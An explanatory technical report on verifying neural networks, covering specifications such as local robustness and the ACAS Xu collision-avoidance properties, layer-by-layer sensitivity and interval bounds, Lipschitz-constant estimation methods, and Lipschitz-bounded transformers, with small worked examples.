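# Verifying neural networks with layer sensitivity bounds and output relations, and what the results certify

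## What there is to verify in a neural network

Neural network verification is the study of how to establish what a trained network will do, including on inputs that nobody has tried. A neural network is a program, but most of its behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data during training, so an engineer can learn little from the source code about what it will output. Researchers and companies have built networks for driving, medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance, where a wrong output can kill someone. Engineers can use two kinds of checks to verify a network as software. One kind bounds how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. The other compares outputs on related inputs, such as an image and a slightly darker copy, and looks for pairs that violate the expected relation.

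### Layers, scores and distances

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function σ to each entry of the result. The output, σ(Wx + b), is the input to the next layer. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

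Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of two ReLUs, and two outputs. Its hidden weights are [[1, 1], [1, −1]], its output weights form the identity matrix, and it has no biases. On the input (1, 2) the hidden layer first computes 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1. ReLU keeps the 3 and turns the −1 into 0. The identity matrix passes both numbers on unchanged, so the output is (3, 0). For any input, the formula is

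f(x₁, x₂) = (max(0, x₁ + x₂), max(0, x₁ − x₂)).

A network that sorts inputs into classes outputs one score per class, and the program normally reports the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. On input (1, 2), the example network reports class 1 with a margin of 3. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) assigns ties to the lowest-numbered class. Ties can be common. The example network outputs (0, 0) for every input with x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, which is a quarter of the plane.

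Many checks also need a norm to measure how far apart two inputs are. For example, the coordinates of (1, 2) and (1.5, 1) differ by 0.5 and 1. The L1 norm adds these differences, giving 1.5. The L2 norm gives the straight-line distance, about 1.12. The L∞ norm takes the largest difference, 1. The perturbation radius of a check is the largest change to an input that the check allows, and its meaning depends on the norm. On an image, an L∞ radius of 0.01 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.01 at once, while an L1 radius of 0.01 limits the sum of the changes across all pixels to 0.01.

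### The wanted function, the real-number network and the deployed network

"The network" can mean three different objects, and a good deal of confusion about verification results comes from sliding between them.

This section distinguishes the function people want, the real-number network and the deployed network. The function people want maps every scan to the right diagnosis. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, represent it as a human decision oracle, and count as erroneous any legitimate input on which the network's top class differs from the human's. Nobody can write this function down for images. The real-number network is the mathematical function that the weights define, computed without rounding, such as the formula for f above. The deployed network is the program that runs, with its number format, order of operations,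 libraries, hardware and input handling.

The real-number network can differ from the intended function because the training data were sparse or misleading, or because training stopped at poor weights. This report calls that difference the learning gap. The deployed network can differ from the real-number network because computers round, because a tool converted the network incorrectly from one file format to another, or because the input code supplies pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network that expects 0 to 1. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the problems with conversion and number formats the implementation gap, and this report uses the term for input errors too. They point out that most verification papers rely on the unstated assumption that a guarantee for the exported file also holds for the program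 it came from.

Different checks give evidence about different gaps. An engineer computes a layer sensitivity bound from the weights, and a typical proof that a relation holds for all pairs of inputs also starts from the weights. Both results apply to the real-number network. They give evidence about the learning gap because they show that f shares some feature with the wanted function, such as giving nearby inputs the same class. Metamorphic testing instead checks the deployed network, by running the program on related inputs and comparing the outputs. Either gap can cause a pair to fail, and a pass covers only the pairs that ran. To isolate the implementation gap, an engineer has to compare the deployed network with a more exact calculation from the same weights, or bound the rounding error.

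### Learned mistakes, implementation faults and the missing right answer

A learned mistake is a wrong output that the trained weights produce even when the code does what its programmers intended. An implementation fault is a departure from that intent in the code itself. The two are hard to tell apart from the outputs alone, as a second small network from Bollig's notes shows. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and an output bias of 0.07. It outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), each close to the larger input. If the network is supposed to compute the maximum, all three outputs are wrong, though the code may be correct. If a programmer then forgets to add the output bias, the faulty program outputs 2.979 for (3, 2), which is closer to 3 than the correct program's output.

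Neither a wrong output nor an improved one shows whether the implementation has a fault. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) write in *Machine Learning Testing* that low accuracy typically results from a combination of the training data, the learning program and the underlying software framework. They use "bug" for an imperfection in any of the three, so the term is broader than "implementation fault".

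A fault in training code can become part of the learning gap, where an engineer who sees only the finished network cannot distinguish it from an ordinary learned mistake. For example, if a script mislabels a tenth of the training images, training still produces weights that define a real-number network like any other, and the deployed network may compute it faithfully.

Ordinary software testing is of limited help with neural networks because there is often no way to tell whether an output is right. A means of telling is called a test oracle, and the lack of one is the test oracle problem. A tester of payroll software can work out the tax by hand, but machine learning programs are often written because nobody knows the answers in advance, a point that Zhang and colleagues trace to the software researchers Davis and Weyuker.

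Labelled test sets partly solve the problem of knowing the correct output. People label thousands of images, and the engineer counts how often the network agrees. But the result is a percentage on a finite sample, and a network expected to be right 95% of the time will get some images wrong even without a fault. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a fault, whereas in payroll software it would prove one. Relations between outputs avoid the need for labels, because a tester who does not know what f(x) should be may still know that it should agree with f(x′) for a related input x′.

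### Testing an input and proving a region

The distinction between tests and proofs in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) is the usual one: a test checks one specific input, and a proof covers every input in a stated region. In symbols, a verifier has to decide whether

for every x in X: ψ(f(x)),

where X is the set of allowed inputs and ψ is the condition on the output. In practice it searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If it finds one, the property fails, and anyone can run the network on that input to confirm it. If it establishes that none exists, it issues a certificate. It may also run out of time and establish nothing. A sound verifier never declares a false property true. A complete one proves every true property, given enough time.

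Take the example network and all inputs within L∞ distance 1 of (1, 2), so that x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. Does the network report class 1 throughout this box? Tests at the four corners give scores of (1, 0), (3, 1), (3, 0) and (5, 0), all class 1, and leave infinitely many inputs untried. A proof takes two cases:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second score is 0 and the first is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1. The margin is at least 1.
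- If x₁ > x₂, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and the scores are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The margin is 2x₂, which is at least 2.

The margin is at least 1 everywhere in the box, so the answer is yes. The cases correspond to whether the second ReLU is on or off. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifiers are usable because they can often rule out most patterns early. Large networks are still difficult to verify, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the difficult range at more than a few million neurons.

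### Six forms of specification

A specification is a precise statement of the property to check. For a classifier of animal photographs, the obvious specification is that it labels dogs as dogs, but we can't state this precisely, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. People write partial specifications instead. In the table, f_j(x) is the j-th output and class(x) is the class the program reports.

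| Specification | Logical form |
|---|---|
| Output range | For every x in X: a ≤ f_j(x) ≤ b |
| Local robustness at x₀ | For every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r: class(x) = class(x₀) |
| Global robustness | For every x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r: f_j(x) and f_j(x′) differ by at most ε, for every j |
| Monotonicity in input i | For every x, x′ in X that agree except that xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ: f_j(x) ≤ f_j(x′) |
| Symmetry | For every x in X: f(T(x)) = S(f(x)), where T changes the input and S is the matching change of the output |
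| Equivalence of networks f and g | For every x in X: f and g give the same class |

An output range limits a network's output but does not specify its exact value. On the box around (1, 2), the example network's first score lies between 1 and 5, but this range does not establish which value is correct for each input.

Local robustness has had most of the attention from researchers, as *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes. It can be stated without knowing the correct class, which makes it appealing but also means that a network can be robust and wrong. The two-case proof above shows that the example network is robust at (1, 2) with radius 1. If the correct class throughout that box is class 2, the same proof shows that the network is wrong at every point in it. Evaluators therefore report verified robust accuracy, which counts a test input only if the network classifies it correctly and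 has a certificate there. Choosing a radius also assumes that all inputs within it should get the same class. Huang and colleagues describe small distance as a stand-in for the human judgement that two inputs show the same thing. If the true boundary between two classes runs through the ball, a network that is robust on the whole ball must be wrong on one side of the boundary.

Global robustness covers all pairs of inputs, not only those that include a chosen point x₀. It has to refer to scores rather than classes, because on any connected set of inputs, a network that reports more than one class will have arbitrarily close pairs with different classes. In the example network, an L∞ change of 0.1 moves each score by at most 0.2. The inputs (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) are 0.1 apart and give scores of (1.05, 0.95) and (0.95, 1.05), so the class changes even though the specification holds. Cordeiro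 and colleagues mention confidence-based robustness as a compromise that allows class changes only near the decision boundary. Pairs are also harder to verify. Katz and colleagues encoded two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and managed the proof only on small networks.

Monotonicity is a suitable property to verify when a network's output should rise with its input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the benchmarks for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. Monotonicity constrains only the direction of change, so an estimator that always returns ten times the true count still passes.

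Under a symmetry property, a change to the input should change the output in a known way or not at all. Bollig describes a network that predicts a candidate's votes from a list of people's ages, where the order of the list should make no difference. In the example network, flipping the sign of x₂ swaps the two scores. For example, (1, 2) gives (3, 0) and (1, −2) gives (0, 3). The scores swap for every input, but the classes do not swap when the scores are tied, since (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) both give (0, 0) and the tie rule assigns both to class 1.

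Equivalence lets an engineer replace a large network with a smaller one, though the smaller one will make all the same mistakes. Equivalence can also be defined in more than one way, for example as equal scores or only as equal classes. Doubling the output weights of the example network changes its output on (1, 2) from (3, 0) to (6, 0), but never changes the class it predicts for any input.

A network can meet these specifications without having learned anything. If it outputs (1, 0) for every input, it is locally and globally robust at every radius, it is monotonic in the non-strict sense of the table, and reordering the inputs doesn't change its output.

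The input set X needs as much care as the condition on the output. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 1.0 or 0.0. Verifiers commonly let it take any value from 0 to 1, because listing the allowed values separately takes a lot of computation. They may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

### ACAS Xu, where engineers could write the specification

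For some systems, people know many of the right answers in advance. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first computed the advice as a lookup table, but the table took more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained networks to reproduce the table. The prototype that Katz and colleagues verified has 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds as inputs. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score, the reverse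 of the usual convention.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated the properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Its input set is a box:

- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- intruder within 0.06 radians of dead ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, so nearly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960

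For every input in the box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This property needs no labelled data and, unlike the robustness properties, distinguishes right advice from wrong. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in networks with continuous inputs.

They tested ten properties, and the failures are more instructive than the successes. Property 3 held on all 42 networks to which it applied. Property 8, which restricts the advice after a "weak left" when vertical separation is large, failed because the network had learned a mistake. The verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain. Property 2, under which "clear of conflict" should never be the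 worst-scoring option for a distant and much slower intruder, failed on 35 of 36 networks. On reflection, people accepted this behaviour and faulted the specification instead, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample shows only that the network and specification disagree, and someone still has to work out which one to change.

Computing time is mostly no longer the obstacle for networks of this size. In 2017, checking property 1 took about 110 hours over 41 networks and timed out on four more. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with an average time limit of about 116 seconds each. The property holds in 139 of these combinations and fails in 47.

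The lookup table also gives ACAS Xu a reference answer across the whole input space, which image classifiers lack. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid design that uses this reference. Engineers divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid values, and a verifier checks for each box whether every advisory the network can produce there is consistent with the table. A network that passes is only as good as the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) verifies the table itself by encoding it as a logical structure and checking properties on it directly. These include a new property 11, which requires the advice "clear of conflict" if the intruder approaches from behind at a lower speed. A plain box of input ranges cannot express this condition because it compares two speeds.

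Even a complete set of such properties would not show that the system prevents collisions, because each property constrains a single output at a single moment, while a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the flight dynamics together. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They still found encounters in which the original networks let the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

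## Measuring how much each layer can amplify a change

The ACAS Xu properties came from engineers who knew what advice an aircraft should get. Without such knowledge, an engineer can still use the weights to compute how much a network's outputs can change when its inputs change slightly. If that amount is small, the outputs can't jump suddenly between nearby inputs.

### Average and maximum sensitivity

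Early work estimated the average change in a network's output. Zeng and Yeung (2001), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron to input and weight perturbations*, studied errors in both the inputs and the weights of a multilayer perceptron, an older name for a feed-forward network. They defined sensitivity as the expected output error over all input and weight values in a given interval. They approximated it for one neuron, then used that result to estimate it for the whole network. Larger errors raised the sensitivity up to a limit that depended on the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. They were surprised to find that adding layers could lower the sensitivity at first and then leave it almost constant.

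Averages like this help people choose an architecture or improve a training method. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, accept those uses but rule the average out for safety verification because it is not sound. For example, the single ReLU g(x) = max(0, 1000x − 999), with x between 0 and 1, outputs 0 until x reaches 0.999 and then climbs steeply to 1. If x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.999 and then rises by 0.001, the output rises by about 0.0005 on average. At x = 0.999 the output rises by 1, about 2,000 times the average, so the average can miss a change large enough to cause an accident.

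Xiang and colleagues use the maximum sensitivity. For an input x and a perturbation radius δ, this is the smallest ε such that every input within δ of x gives an output within ε of f(x). They measure both distances in the L∞ norm.

### The algorithm, one layer at a time

The algorithm first runs the network on x to get each neuron's nominal output. It then goes through the layers in order. For each layer, δ is the most that any of the layer's inputs can change.

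1. Bound each neuron's weighted sum. The sum rises furthest when every input with a positive weight goes up by δ and every input with a negative weight goes down by δ. It therefore lies within δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) of its nominal value.
2. Apply the activation function to the two ends of that range. If the function never decreases, every value in between lands between the two results.
3. Note which of the two results is further from the neuron's nominal output, and by how much.
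4. Keep the largest of these distances in the layer. This is the layer sensitivity.
5. Use it as the δ of the next layer.

Xiang and colleagues state the first step as a pair of optimisation problems and add that the solutions can be written down in advance, as above. They require only that the activation function meet the condition in step 2. ReLU, tanh and the logistic function meet it, but GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, does not, because it dips slightly below zero before it rises.

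Here is the calculation for the example network, f(x₁, x₂) = (max(0, x₁ + x₂), max(0, x₁ − x₂)), at the input (1, 2) with δ = 0.5.

| Neuron | Nominal sum | Range of the sum | Range after activation | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 3 | [2, 4] | [2, 4] | 1 |
| Hidden 2 | −1 | [−2, 0] | [0, 0] | 0 |
| Output 1 | 3 | [2, 4] | [2, 4] | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 1 |

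The hidden layer's sensitivity is 1, the larger of 1 and 0. The output layer then starts from the nominal values (3, 0) with δ = 1, so the first score lies in [2, 4] and the second in [−1, 1].

The second range is far too wide. The second score is a ReLU output passed on unchanged, so it can never be negative, and for these inputs it is always 0. The error enters at step 4, where the algorithm passes on the first hidden neuron's change of 1 for both hidden neurons, even though the second cannot change at all.

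### Keeping one range per neuron

Interval propagation skips step 4 and passes each neuron's own range to the next layer. The output layer therefore receives [2, 4] and [0, 0], so one score lies in [2, 4] and the other is 0. Both ranges are exact. Reducing the per-neuron ranges to one number saves almost no work, because the first two steps produce them anyway.

The difference also affects the margin. Suppose the engineer adds an output neuron that subtracts the second score from the first, with weights 1 and −1 on the hidden neurons. The margin is 3 and can change by at most 1, so its true range is [2, 4], which interval propagation gives. The single-number algorithm returns a change of 2, which gives [1, 5]. Xiang and colleagues present their result as the maximum sensitivity, but for more than one layer it is in general only an upper bound, which is still sound.

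The network in their first worked example has two inputs, five tanh neurons and two outputs. At the input (0.5, 0.5), with δ = 0.1, its most sensitive hidden neuron can change by up to 0.162 and its least sensitive by up to 0.046. Using 0.162 for all five neurons gives a bound of 0.72 on the output change, while using each neuron's own largest change lowers the bound to 0.49.

Interval propagation has its own weakness because it tracks each neuron's range separately, ignoring that neurons depend on the same inputs. At (2, 0) with δ = 0.5, both hidden neurons of the small network range over [1, 3], so the interval for the margin is [−2, 2]. But both ReLUs are on throughout this box, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which stays within [−1, 1]. The wider interval includes cases where one hidden neuron is at 3 and the other at 1, which would need x₂ to be 1 or −1, outside the box.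 This excess can build up from layer to layer. Splitting the input set into smaller boxes reduces it but requires more runs.

### A bound for every input at once

Both procedures start from one input, so the engineer has to repeat them for each new input. Operator norms give a bound that holds for every pair of inputs. The operator norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix W is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v. Lengths are Euclidean from here on unless stated otherwise.

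The derivation, which Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give in full, is short. Let u and v be two inputs to a layer. The bias cancels when we subtract, so the weighted sums differ by W(u − v), whose length is at most ‖W‖ × ‖u − v‖. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's outputs are no further apart than its weighted sums. The outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the factors multiply:

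‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖x − x′‖.

The product of the norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network. The same argument works for tanh, the logistic function and several other common activations. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, list these activations and max-pooling as having a Lipschitz constant of 1.

In the example network, the hidden layer's matrix maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), and the squares of these add up to 2(x₁² + x₂²). The matrix therefore stretches every vector by a factor of √2, so its operator norm is √2. The output matrix is the identity, with norm 1, so the score vector moves at most √2 times as far as the input.

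For classification, we want to bound the margin. Tobler and colleagues replace the last matrix with the difference between the rows of the two competing classes, here (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), whose length is √2. The margin's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √2 × √2 = 2. This helps most when the two rows are similar. An output matrix with rows (5, 0) and (5, 1) has an operator norm of about 7.1, but the difference between its rows has length 1 because the large weights change both scores by the same amount.

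The bound of 2 is exact, because wherever both ReLUs are on, the margin is 2x₂, which changes by 2 for each unit of x₂. But at (1, 2) only the first ReLU is on, so the margin is x₁ + x₂ and a unit step changes it by at most √2. A global bound must hold even where the margin changes fastest, so it can be too high at the input an engineer cares about.

A layer's operator norm depends on how distance is measured. For L∞ distances, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is 2 for the hidden layer. Step 1 of the maximum sensitivity algorithm uses the same sum.

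### Computing the norm from the safe side

Computing the L∞ norm takes one pass of additions. The Euclidean norm of a large matrix requires an iterative approximation. If the approximation approaches the true norm from below, the computed norm and the resulting Lipschitz constant are too small, and a certificate based on that constant can be false.

Power iteration is the standard method for estimating the norm of W. It starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescaling it to length 1 each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖. The norm is by definition the largest such ratio, so the estimate is always less than or equal to it.

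Gram iteration, described in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023), repeatedly replaces the matrix W with WᵀW. Each replacement squares the operator norm. After n replacements, the method takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, so the result is an upper bound for any n.

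The matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone has norm 2. Starting power iteration from (1, 1) gives:

| Repetitions | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Power iteration started from the vector (0, 1) would return 1 at every step, because that vector has no component in the direction of greatest stretch. A random starting vector will almost never lack that component entirely, but the component can be small, which slows convergence. Convergence is also slow when the matrix stretches two directions almost equally. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, power iteration had not converged after 2,000 iterations, while Gram iteration reached the reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12. Gram iteration is slow when the two largest stretches are exactly equal. For the example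 network's hidden matrix, which has such a tie, its successive estimates are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, converging to 1.414.

Power iteration remains useful during training, where a slightly low estimate does little harm. Tobler and colleagues train with a fast method that does not guarantee an upper bound, then recompute the bounds by Gram iteration before certifying anything.

Gram iteration, the safer method, takes more computation than power iteration because it multiplies whole matrices rather than vectors. The matrix entries also grow so fast that the program must rescale them at every step and undo the rescaling exactly at the end. Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions, which took tens of hours for one large input layer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with an added allowance for rounding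 and computed all the norms of the same network in 19.5 seconds.

An engineer could skip the iteration and use the plain Frobenius norm, which is also an upper bound. Murray found that simple formulas of this kind overestimated the norm of each hidden layer in his networks by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all the layers, the overestimate was between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, enough to make every certificate vacuous.

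Convolutional layers, which slide one small filter over a whole image, need another step because the full matrix is enormous. Delattre and colleagues use the Fourier transform to split it into many small blocks, one per image position, and take the largest block norm. This split is valid only if the filter wraps round at the image's edges, but most networks pad the edges with zeros. For those networks, an engineer can get an upper bound by computing the norm for an image enlarged by the zero border. The zero-padded layer's matrix is part of the enlarged image's matrix, and part of a matrix never has a larger norm than the whole.

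### Why products grow loose with depth

Even when each layer's norm is exact, the product of the norms can be far larger than the network's true maximum amplification. The product is exact only if the change that one layer amplifies most leaves the activation function in the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

For example, suppose ten layers alternately double the first coordinate and double the second, with ReLUs in between. Every layer has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But each coordinate doubles only five times, so the network's exact Lipschitz constant is 2⁵ = 32.

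Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Each activation layer then makes the product too large by a factor of about π, so with five linear layers the product is roughly 100 times too large. Real weights are not random, so Scaman and Virmaux also trained networks with 20 neurons per layer and only two inputs, which allows a grid search over the input space to approximate the exact constant very well.

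| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is 5 times too large for four layers and more than 1,000 times too large for ten. In contrast, Zeng and Yeung found that extra layers lowered the average or barely changed it.

Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip improves on multiplying the layers' separate bounds. It takes the layers in consecutive pairs and searches for the on-off pattern of the ReLUs between them that amplifies a change the most. For wide layers they replace the full search with a greedy one, which can miss the worst pattern, so its result is not a guaranteed upper bound. The greedy result was within 1% of the full search wherever they could compare the two. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product of the layers' bounds was 36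 million and the greedy search gave about 5 million, but nobody could say how far either figure was from the true maximum amplification.

Measuring the slope only at real data points underestimates the network's maximum slope. For the ten-layer network, the steepest slope at any data point was 10.0, but the grid search found a slope of 17.1 elsewhere.

### The exact constant is hard to compute

For a small ReLU network, we can find the exact constant by trying every on-off pattern of its ReLUs. Within each pattern the network is linear, so its slope is easy to calculate. The example network's margin has a steepest slope of 2 with both ReLUs on, √2 with either one alone, and 0 with both off. The exact constant is the largest of these, 2.

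The number of patterns can double with every ReLU, and a fundamentally faster method is unlikely to exist, because Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer. Their proof takes a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, and constructs weight matrices for which the Lipschitz constant is the answer. Researchers still compute exact constants for small networks with mixed-integer programming or branch-and-bound search, as *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) recounts, but these methods take exponential time in the worst case.

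### Semidefinite bounds

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab et al., 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that falls between the easily computed product and the exact constant. It uses the fact that the slope between any two points on a ReLU's graph lies between 0 and 1. When the input changes, the output never changes in the opposite direction or by more than the input did.

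A network that computes |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) shows how this helps. Its hidden weights are 1 and −1 and its output weights are 1 and 1. Both matrices have norm √2, so the product is 2, though |x| never changes faster than x does. Let x change by d and the two ReLU outputs by a and b. The fact about slopes gives a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0. Adding twice each of these to the squared output change can only increase it:

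(a + b)² ≤ (a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) = d² − (d − a + b)² ≤ d².

The output therefore never changes by more than the input, so 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant. The key step was choosing 2 as the multiplier for both inequalities. For a larger network, LipSDP searches for one nonnegative multiplier per neuron and the smallest constant that this kind of argument can prove. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers handle it well at moderate size.

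LipSDP is still not exact. If we change the output weights in this example to 1 and −1, the network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, so the exact constant is again 1. But LipSDP's inequalities treat each neuron separately, so they allow both ReLUs to be on at once, which would give a slope of 2. The LipSDP bound therefore can't be lower than 2.

The 2019 paper also allowed multipliers that link different neurons, which should have tightened the bounds. Other researchers then found counterexamples to that version, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only separate multipliers. Anyone running an older implementation should check which version it contains.

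The main drawback is the size of the matrix, which has rows for the neurons of every hidden layer. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore describes the method as often tight but heavy on time and memory for deep networks. Using one multiplier per layer instead of one per neuron makes the method faster but the bound looser. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) speeds up the method without loosening the bound. Only neighbouring layers interact, so most of the matrix is zero, and the paper uses this to split the large condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones.

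ECLipsE, from 2024, works through the network in order, solving one small problem per layer. Its running time grows in proportion to depth, but its memory use does not grow with depth. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula and gives a somewhat looser bound.

All of these bounds are global. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the layer-by-layer approach to a ball around a chosen input, where each neuron's slope often has a narrower range. In the example network, the second ReLU stays off for every input within Euclidean distance 0.7 of (1, 2), so its slope there is 0, and the margin's constant drops from 2 to √2. Xu and Sivaranjani found that for very small balls their bounds came close to the slope of the network at the centre, which no valid bound can go below. This approach requires a new bound for each chosen input, whereas a global constant holds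 for all inputs.

### Transformers

The product argument fails for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because of its central component, self-attention. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. In self-attention, each token's new vector is a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on the vectors themselves. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

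Three tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Suppose their values are 0, 10 and −10, and the first token takes an average of all three, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its value times the first token's value. All three products are 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first token's value increases slightly, weight shifts towards 10 and away from −10, and the average rises 67 times as fast as that value. With 100 and −100 instead, it rises 6,667 times as fast. This ratio grows without limit as the other two values move further from 0, so no single number K can bound it for all inputs.

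Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture until a bound existed:

- They divided the products inside attention by the vector dimension d instead of its square root. With further scaling, this gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its input vectors have norm at most 1.
- A standard transformer adds each block's output to its input, which can double the constant at every block even if the block's own constant is only 1. They took a weighted average of the two instead.
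- They removed layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size and can magnify small ones enormously.
- After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap.

A small model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% validation accuracy with a Lipschitz constant below 2. The results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, were much less encouraging:

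| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy | Largest activation seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the standard one after training on four times as much text, but its bound is too large to be useful for verification. The bound guarantees that the outputs change by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, and the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the true sensitivity is far lower, because the activations stayed small on a batch of 393,000 tokens. But a sample, like an average, can't rule out higher sensitivity on some other input.

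Murray cites work from 2026 that applies Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters, so size is not the only obstacle. Training also matters a great deal. Newhouse and colleagues trained two plain feed-forward image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, one by a standard method and one with capped norms. The bound was 7,619 for the standard network and 15.2 for the one with capped norms, which also held up better against deliberate attacks.

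The bounds for language models apply to changes in the vectors that represent tokens, but a text can change only by whole tokens. In the 145-million-parameter models, the vectors that enter the network have norm at most 1, so swapping one token for another can move a vector by up to 2. A bound of 10 then allows the outputs to move by up to 20.

A classifier can also have a small constant simply because its scores are small. Newhouse and colleagues repeat an observation by Béthune and colleagues that dividing all the scores of a classifier with constant L by L gives a classifier with constant 1 and the same predictions. Halving the example network's scores lowers the margin's constant from 2 to 1, but it also lowers the margin at (1, 2) from 3 to 1.5, so the ratio of margin to constant stays at 1.5.

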